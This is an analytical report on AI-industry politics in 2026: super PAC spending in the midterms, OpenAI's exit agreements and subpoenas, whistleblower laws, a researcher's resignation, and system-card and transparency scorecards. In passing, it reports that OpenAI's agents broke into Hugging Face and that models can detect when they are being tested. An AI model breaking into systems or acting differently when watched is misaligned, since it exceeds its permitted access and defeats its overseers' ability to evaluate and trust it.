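Of the two AI networks, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to their own or press counts. Fairshake spent $166 million. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together. Musk also has business interests in rockets, cars and a social network, so his total can't be counted as spending on AI policy. The same caution applies to Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $116 million in all, mainly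 to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Bores, the state Assembly member who wrote New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by mid-February Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million against him and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000. By the end of the race, Think Big had spent about $8 million against him and Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $15 million for him. Earlier counts put Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending at $13.2 million.

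Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had 39.1% and Bores had 35%, according to HR NEWS (2026).

The race is poor evidence that spending decides elections, even though Leading the Future could claim to have defeated Bores, who wrote a major AI law. AI money on Bores's side outweighed the money against him by nearly two to one. The retiring congressman Jerry Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg also endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million to help him. Crediting Think Big with the result would require showing that its $8 million mattered more than all of these factors.

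Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores, because they let him run as an opponent of the AI industry. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". This may be true, but a losing candidate has reason to say it. Another super PAC, DREAM NYC, supported Bores and had ties to his campaign that a watchdog group said might amount to illegal coordination, according to Transformer.

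It is less clear what voters learned about AI from the advertisements. Spending reports list the payee, amount and purpose, but not the script. Leading the Future's strategists publicly attacked Bores for AI legislation that they called "ideological and politically motivated". *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* complains that groups in these races kept their AI policy agenda separate from their campaign messages. A voter could therefore see an advertisement without learning that it was paid for because of AI regulation. This also makes it harder to treat an election result as evidence of what voters think about AI policy.

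The race hurt Leading the Future. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI employees objected strongly and that Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself from the group and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

### The November results

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them (59%) won. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 (85%) had won when Bloomberg published its count. Two of the 48 races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were still uncalled, and wins in both would have raised Leading the Future's rate to 90%.

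A win rate like this can be very weak evidence of influence. A group that backs 40 candidates in seats their party wins 97% of the time, and eight in even races, should expect about 43 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, often people with little record on AI, so its 85% win rate may mostly reflect its choice of favourites. In May, Fox News (2026) described two of the Senate candidates Leading the Future was backing, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, as front-runners.

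Public First's Republican arm also spent $808,341 supporting Hern, according to Transformer. Because the two groups that backed him have opposing policies, his election can't be a victory for one policy over the other.

The rates also count every race equally. Public First's Democratic and Republican arms had reported $26.4 million in spending for or against candidates by December 1, and 57% of it went to supporting Bores, who lost. The simple rate understates Leading the Future's success because it leaves out the defeat of Bores, whom the network opposed. His defeat was probably the result it most wanted.

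Donors also can't be sure how the candidates they back will vote once elected. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida but had endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails. Public First has more reason to expect support from two of the winners it backed, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, because both had already written state AI laws.

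### The retreat from contested races

After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close contests. An Intercept analysis that HR NEWS summarised found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general elections. By October 26, Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election and Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, although Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash.

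UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported Leading the Future's explanation that money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape her approach to AI. This is plausible because fewer people vote in primaries and the winner in a safe district usually goes on to Congress. The Intercept says the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become. Both explanations could be true. Public First also withdrew, despite supporting the more popular side of the debate over regulation, which suggests that fear of voters was not the only reason.

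In one large exception, Leading the Future's affiliates American Mission and Building the Future spent about $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, as her race tightened. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

### Whether voters punished AI money

Polls and city votes strongly suggest that the public distrusts the AI industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A Fox News poll in the spring found that 56% of voters thought AI was hurting job creation and 21% thought it was helping. Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres.

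Bores argued after the vote that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Miller and colleagues collected similar judgments from Democrats and from a Republican technology lobbyist, who said the message about beating China had failed. Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate from Ohio, was among the candidates who won after campaigning on unease about data centres.

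But Democrats did well across the country, so many Republicans with AI money would probably have lost without it. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. If voters had been punishing opponents of AI regulation specifically, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better than other Republicans, and nobody has yet shown that they did. An exit poll measures what voters think of AI, not whether AI changed their vote, and HR NEWS noted that AI did not rank high in other polls among the issues that decided votes. Graham's defeat shows that late AI money could not save a candidate in trouble, but it doesn't show that the money caused the trouble.

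### Deterrence and the case for a counterweight

Election spending can benefit an industry even when its candidates lose. A state legislator who saw Think Big spend $8 million on one primary may decide that writing an AI bill is not worth the risk, and that decision will go unrecorded. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, told Scripps News that the spending was working and would "pay off once the new Congress takes office".

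Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, predicts the opposite: he expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. Roll-call votes in the new Congress would test this only partly, because leaders may never bring a controversial bill to a vote. Opponents of regulation also have the easier task, because they need to stop a bill in only one chamber. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes. Allies in dozens of safe seats could help the network block a bill even if all of them would have won without its support.

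Public First counters deterrence by promising lawmakers financial support. Carson said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". The offer is credible because Public First spent far more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. But Bores lost, which shows the limit of the offer, since a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill may care more about keeping her career than about who pays for her advertisements.

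When Anthropic announced its first gift, it presented the money as a counterweight to the "vast resources" that had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards. It added that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency duties should not apply to smaller developers. In July it went further than the state disclosure laws it had supported, calling for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such a power could seriously harm Anthropic's own interests, which makes it harder to dismiss the policy as a way to burden rivals.

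Critics reply that both networks let people with a financial stake in AI buy political influence, and that a company can benefit from strict rules as well as weak ones. Tighter export controls on chips, for example, could benefit Anthropic. Both networks also fund separate arms for each party and back candidates for reasons that voters may not learn. Public First raises most of its campaign money from donors it doesn't name.

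Calling Public First the weaker side has become less accurate. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) still described safety groups as far behind in fundraising. That was true of cash in the super PACs, where Leading the Future had $31.5 million and Public First's three committees together had about $2.1 million, but it leaves out the nonprofit's money. By November, Public First claimed to have spent more on the midterms than its rival. Lawmakers who want stricter AI rules now have a well-funded ally, though much of its money comes from a developer those rules would govern.

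## Treatment of critics and departing employees

Former employees can be an AI company's best-informed critics. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Vox reported in May of that year that this promise lasted for life and that the agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

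### Exit and severance agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign its exit agreement, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Many companies offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, and an employee who declines loses only that money. OpenAI was threatening to take back compensation its employees had already earned. Vox also reported that OpenAI could exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could turn their equity into cash.

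Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the equity provision, that it embarrassed him, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, former employees could have stayed quiet to protect their equity, and there would be no record of what they would otherwise have said.

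Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. They still had to keep company information confidential. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

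Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism of the company, and that some had not made clear whether people could disclose the ban. He said that Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. These agreements came with severance pay, and nothing public suggests that they threatened vested equity. But Anthropic made the change only after the reports about OpenAI, and McCandlish's assurance did not cover other criticism, such as criticism of the company's lobbying.

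### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to outside critics during a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 over its plan to turn itself into a more conventional company. The recipients were nonprofits that had criticised the plan or campaigned for AI regulation. NBC News counted at least seven, including Encode, which had supported California's SB 53, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that OpenAI also subpoenaed the 76-year-old San Francisco Foundation, and that OpenAI searched for links to Musk without success.

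Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home in August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know who funded his group and which journalists, congressional offices and others it had talked to about the restructuring.

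Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by saying that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating his apparent allies. That was a fair question to ask Encode, because a court should know if one side is paying for an outside group's support, but Kwon's defense does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill. The San Francisco Foundation had led a coalition that asked California's Attorney General to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, but opposing OpenAI's restructuring is poor evidence of working for Musk.

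In a US federal case, a company's lawyers can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. If the recipient objects, the lawyers must ask the court to enforce it. Calvin said that Encode objected and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter, so the court does not appear to have ruled on whether that subpoena was proper. He also said that the magistrate judge criticised how OpenAI gathered evidence in the case more broadly.

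Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the subpoenas "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoena to Encode "doesn’t seem great". Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so broad demands do not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But a small nonprofit must pay for a lawyer whatever the motive, and people may be less willing to confide in a group that might have to hand over their messages.

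Pressure can also be informal. Transformer quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that several people at think tanks had told him their bosses might hear about it if Nvidia disliked their work. The claim is hard to check because his sources were anonymous, though people who fear retaliation have reason to withhold their names.

### Undisclosed funding of media and advocacy

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett refers to a "documented case" of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. His source is Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (April 2026), which has strong evidence that AI produced the site but much weaker evidence about who paid for it.

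Johnston began investigating when Calvin received an email from "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus and offered only a written interview. Johnston found no evidence that such a reporter existed. He ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written.

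AI detectors can be wrong, but Johnston also examined the code that the site sent to visitors' browsers. The code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". The site's records showed that an automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and that Acutus published them anyway. A Harvard professor had given Acutus an interview, apparently believing that it was the work of independent journalists.

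Acutus doesn't disclose who runs it. Johnston connected it to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, because the firm's president had shared Acutus articles and was a source in one, and the site's coverage often suited the firm's clients. One of those clients is Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, the super PAC network funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Johnston inferred from this that "OpenAI's super PAC" may have been using the site.

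Johnston found no payment from Leading the Future or OpenAI to Novus or Acutus. Only about 15% of the 94 articles concerned AI. Others favoured drug companies, property groups and Republican Senate candidates, so Novus may have been serving many clients, or Targeted Victory may have hired it for unrelated work. Johnston is also a party to the dispute, since OpenAI had subpoenaed his group, and his article includes no reply from any of the organisations. Barnett's description is stronger than this evidence supports, because even a payment from Leading the Future would not show that OpenAI had funded the site.

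The evidence is better for two other campaigns. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, had used outside firms to recruit left-leaning lifestyle and family influencers without disclosing who was paying for their posts. This account comes from a summary of her article by Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. After Lorenz and the Midas Project exposed several anonymous accounts on X, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

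OpenAI's connection to these campaigns is disputed. Employees pressed Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, about Leading the Future, and on June 1, 2026, OpenAI published a statement saying that it neither directed the group nor knew about its operations. It also said that groups working on AI policy should not use astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public support. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say".

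Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two strategists made all the decisions. OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane had advised the super PAC when it was starting but had no current role.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Leamer said that Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' gifts to the network could have reached the group even though they never donated to it directly. OpenAI's denial would then be accurate but not very informative. After OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, Build American AI endorsed it too, while another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the network's other main funder, opposed it. This suggests that OpenAI's views influence the network but doesn't show that the company directs it.

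### What employees can report, and to whom

An employee may know which test her company left out of a system card, or whether managers overruled the person who ran it. She can also be wrong, because she may see only one part of a large project or hold a grudge. Some of what she knows could help a competitor or someone trying to get around a model's safeguards. Whistleblower laws address these risks by protecting reports to people who can investigate them, but not every public disclosure.

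Ordinary whistleblower laws fit AI badly because most of them protect reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model may not be illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current US law would have protected her.

SB 53 covers some of these warnings. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. But the law also protects reports that a company has violated it, for example by breaking its own published safety framework, even if no catastrophe is involved. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report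 problems internally.

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is below the catastrophic scale that SB 53 requires.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) |
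|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Protected subjects | Dangers from catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Security lapses; violations of federal law on AI; failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers |
| Protected recipients | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Congress, federal authorities and the employer |
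| Posts to the public | Not protected | Not protected |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53's narrow definition of a protected employee could matter as much as its threshold. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents might discover a serious danger and still not qualify for the law's protection. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a legal violation, but not necessarily if she reported a danger that involved no violation.

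Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the accusation. SB 53 helps protected employees in such disputes by shifting the burden of proof to the company once they show that a report contributed to their dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This would help the executive only if her complaint concerned a subject the law protects.

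The federal bill has wide support but has not passed. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported that 22 groups had endorsed it and said restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements were discouraging people from coming forward. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

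If the bill has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will expire and someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This need not hurt the bill, since half its original sponsors are Democrats.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

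Most of what Coxon wrote was opinion or prediction. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He also argued that no company could safely build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

He wrote that many executives and senior researchers at the companies sounded measured in the press but admitted their fears in private, according to a translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. His testimony is useful because he had worked at both companies, but he did not name the executives or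 publish anything that would let outsiders check it.

He did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failure. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he feared pressure to race would lead companies to skip oversight steps. He also said that models can now detect when people are testing them, which researchers had already reported. His confidentiality obligations may have kept him from saying more, or he may have had no hidden misconduct to report.

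Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. This makes it harder to dismiss the post as marketing for Anthropic. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in one of the companies he was criticising. Giving up money suggests that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, recalls in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that in 2023 a former OpenAI engineer was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

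The two whistleblower measures would have given Coxon little protection, because they don't cover public posts and he resigned rather than being fired. Even if he had taken his concerns to the Attorney General, he might not have qualified as a protected employee under SB 53 because he worked on pre-training. The federal bill also might not count a general warning about a race as a specific danger.

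Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research meant to ensure that AI systems act as people intend. He wrote in a reply that Coxon was "correct" that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. His timeframe was several years longer than Coxon's, which ran to the end of this decade.

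Hubinger added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to have one, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. His assessment is more useful to a regulator than Coxon's forecast because he leads the work he was assessing. His willingness to say this publicly suggests that Anthropic gave senior staff considerable freedom to speak, at least on this subject. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

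Some commentators thought the resignation was part of a campaign for regulation that would favour Anthropic. Erick Erickson argued this in a Townhall column that he said Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written almost entirely. According to the column, the Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's post, and the first three accounts to promote the post belonged to people whose groups had received money through a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon had also received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another investor. Of 3,500 accounts that reposted him, 76% were foreign.

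The timing shows that Coxon planned his announcement with a newspaper, but people who resign in protest often do that. The foreign accounts are weak evidence, since Coxon is British and most users of X live outside the United States. The column also says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first major funding round, but Tallinn led it.

The funding links deserve more attention because some of the same people have invested in Anthropic and paid for advocacy that could lead to rules Anthropic can afford more easily than smaller rivals can. Readers should know this when the groups they fund promote a story. But people worried about AI might fund both a company they consider careful and groups that want regulation, without directing either. Erickson's case shares a weakness with Johnston's case about Acutus, because both show connections between people but no payment or instruction for the act in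 question. Erickson also has to explain why Anthropic would want one of its researchers to call it irresponsible while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

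## System cards and the outside scorecards of developer transparency

Coxon told the public what he feared, but he published nothing about any particular model. Outsiders depend mainly on system cards for information about individual models. In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others agreed to publish a report with each significant new model. The report would cover safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the model's main limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave.

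The developer decides almost everything else, including which tests to run, which results to publish and whether to name outside testers. Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it could also publish no system card at all. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

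### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, saying that it beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days the company had offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users without publishing any safety results. On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model but regarded the release as "experimental". She said Google would publish a card when the model went into full production.

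The card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release. Nolan describes it as six pages long and TIME as eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. On April 28, when the public had been using the model for more than a month, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google concluded in it that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, and it published a longer technical report in late June.

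Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) covered the first complaints that Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international summit. Google and other developers had signed the summit promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in Seoul in 2024. On August 29, 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the commitments. The signatories, who included former defence secretary Des Browne and Bishop of Oxford Steven Croft, called the delay in publishing the model card "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

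They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name every government agency and outside group that tests a model, with dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models.

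PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* cites two of the Seoul commitments. Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. The charge against Google is weak on the first commitment, because that commitment sets no date for publishing results and Google said it had tested the model before release. PauseAI itself claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment.

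The charge is much stronger on the second promise. In April Google did not answer when Fortune asked directly whether AISI had tested the model, and PauseAI found no answer in the technical reports that followed. Google answered only when TIME was preparing its article on the letter. It named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said that AISI had received the model after its release. A reader of Google's statement about "rigorous safety checks" would probably have assumed that the British government had tested the model before release.

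Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool in February 2025, the same delay as Google's. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. xAI launched Grok 4 in July, and TIME reported on August 29 that the company had still not released a safety report for it. The model card is dated August 20, so xAI may have published it shortly before or after the article. In either case, users had the model for about six weeks without a card. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said that his group chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the letter is not evidence that Google was the worst offender.

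### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

Single cases like these depend on which company a campaigner picks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on the same 100 questions about what they disclose, giving one point for each satisfactory answer. Thirty-four questions cover the resources behind a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

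The researchers invited 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers, working separately, then scored every answer and agreed on 89.4% of them. After settling the rest by discussion, they sent the scores to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more.

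Outside scorecards often give no points for general statements. For example, OpenAI's system card for its o3 model lists the public internet, partners, users and human trainers as the sources of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this passage zero points on the question of how the company acquired its data.

Three of the questions cover what a reader would most want from a system card. The table shows how the five main US developers did on them, along with each company's total score.

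| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 | Grok 3 |
| Published results of risk tests at release | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Named the outside parties hired to test risks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published tests of how well its safeguards work | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total score out of 100 | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 | 14 |
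| Change since 2024 | −5 | −14 | −6 | −29 | New in 2025 |

Google scored six points higher than OpenAI overall, even though it failed all three of these questions and OpenAI passed them. The total score is therefore a poor guide to how much a company discloses about safety. The first question requires publication at release, so a company that publishes its card three weeks later would not earn the point. None of the 100 questions directly covers whether a card describes the model's known failures, although companies probably have the most reason to leave these out.

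The developers have since replaced all of these models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* listed Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of one capability ranking in November 2026. But Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 scores in October 2026.

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. As a group, the 13 companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use the models after release.

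The fall of 17 points exaggerates how much companies changed. The nine companies that appear in both editions lost only about 6 points on average, because large gains by IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, offset much of the decline elsewhere. Most of the remaining difference comes from the change in which companies were scored, since the four added in 2025 averaged 21.5. The questions also became harder, which may explain part of the 6-point fall. Fifty-five were new and only nine were unchanged.

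Some companies became more secretive, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent, but no such report for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

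### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers.
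- Current harms (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how a company identifies, measures, reduces and manages risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
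- Information sharing (10) covers published specifications, incident reports, voluntary pledges and lobbying on safety rules.

FLI's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Sharon Li, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. The experts graded against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. FLI averaged the grades on the US scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

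The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so the reasons below come from its published findings and its recommendations to each company.

| Company | Grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Best on openness and governance, but it weakened its pledge to pause and sets few measurable risk limits |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Broad testing and varied outside testers, but its leaders can overrule its safety advisory group |
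| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | A fuller safety framework, but no clear body that can stop a release against executives' wishes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | A more detailed framework, but it enforces an agreement that bans criticism of the company |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | More open than other Chinese developers, but it has no published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Better benchmark results than expected, but no published framework |
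| xAI | F (0.65) | No sign of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that ties dangerous test results to release decisions |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No published framework, and it leaves extreme risks to the government |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No full framework, weak benchmark results, and leaders who play down extreme risks |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in risk assessment, the domain closest to what a system card covers, while Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. Google's grade suggests that its testing and reporting had caught up with those of its two closest rivals, although the experts assessed more than the system card. FLI criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its models can do AI research.

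No company received more than a D+ for existential safety. That was Anthropic's lowest grade, and its highest was a B+ for information sharing. It did far better at telling the public about its work than at convincing the experts that it could control much more capable AI. The experts received their evidence about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C does not reflect that incident.

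### Full disclosure of a weak policy

FLI's whistleblowing indicators show how a company can do well on disclosure and badly on safety. They separately measure how much of its whistleblowing policy a company has published, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raise concerns.

Suppose a company posts its whole whistleblowing policy online. The policy lets employees report only illegal conduct, only to the company's own lawyers, and says that agreements not to criticise the company still apply. The company should score well on the first indicator because it has published everything, but badly on the second because an engineer who believes that a legal release is dangerous has no protection. Stanford's index has a single question about whistleblowing, whether the developer discloses a protection policy, and this company might well earn the point.

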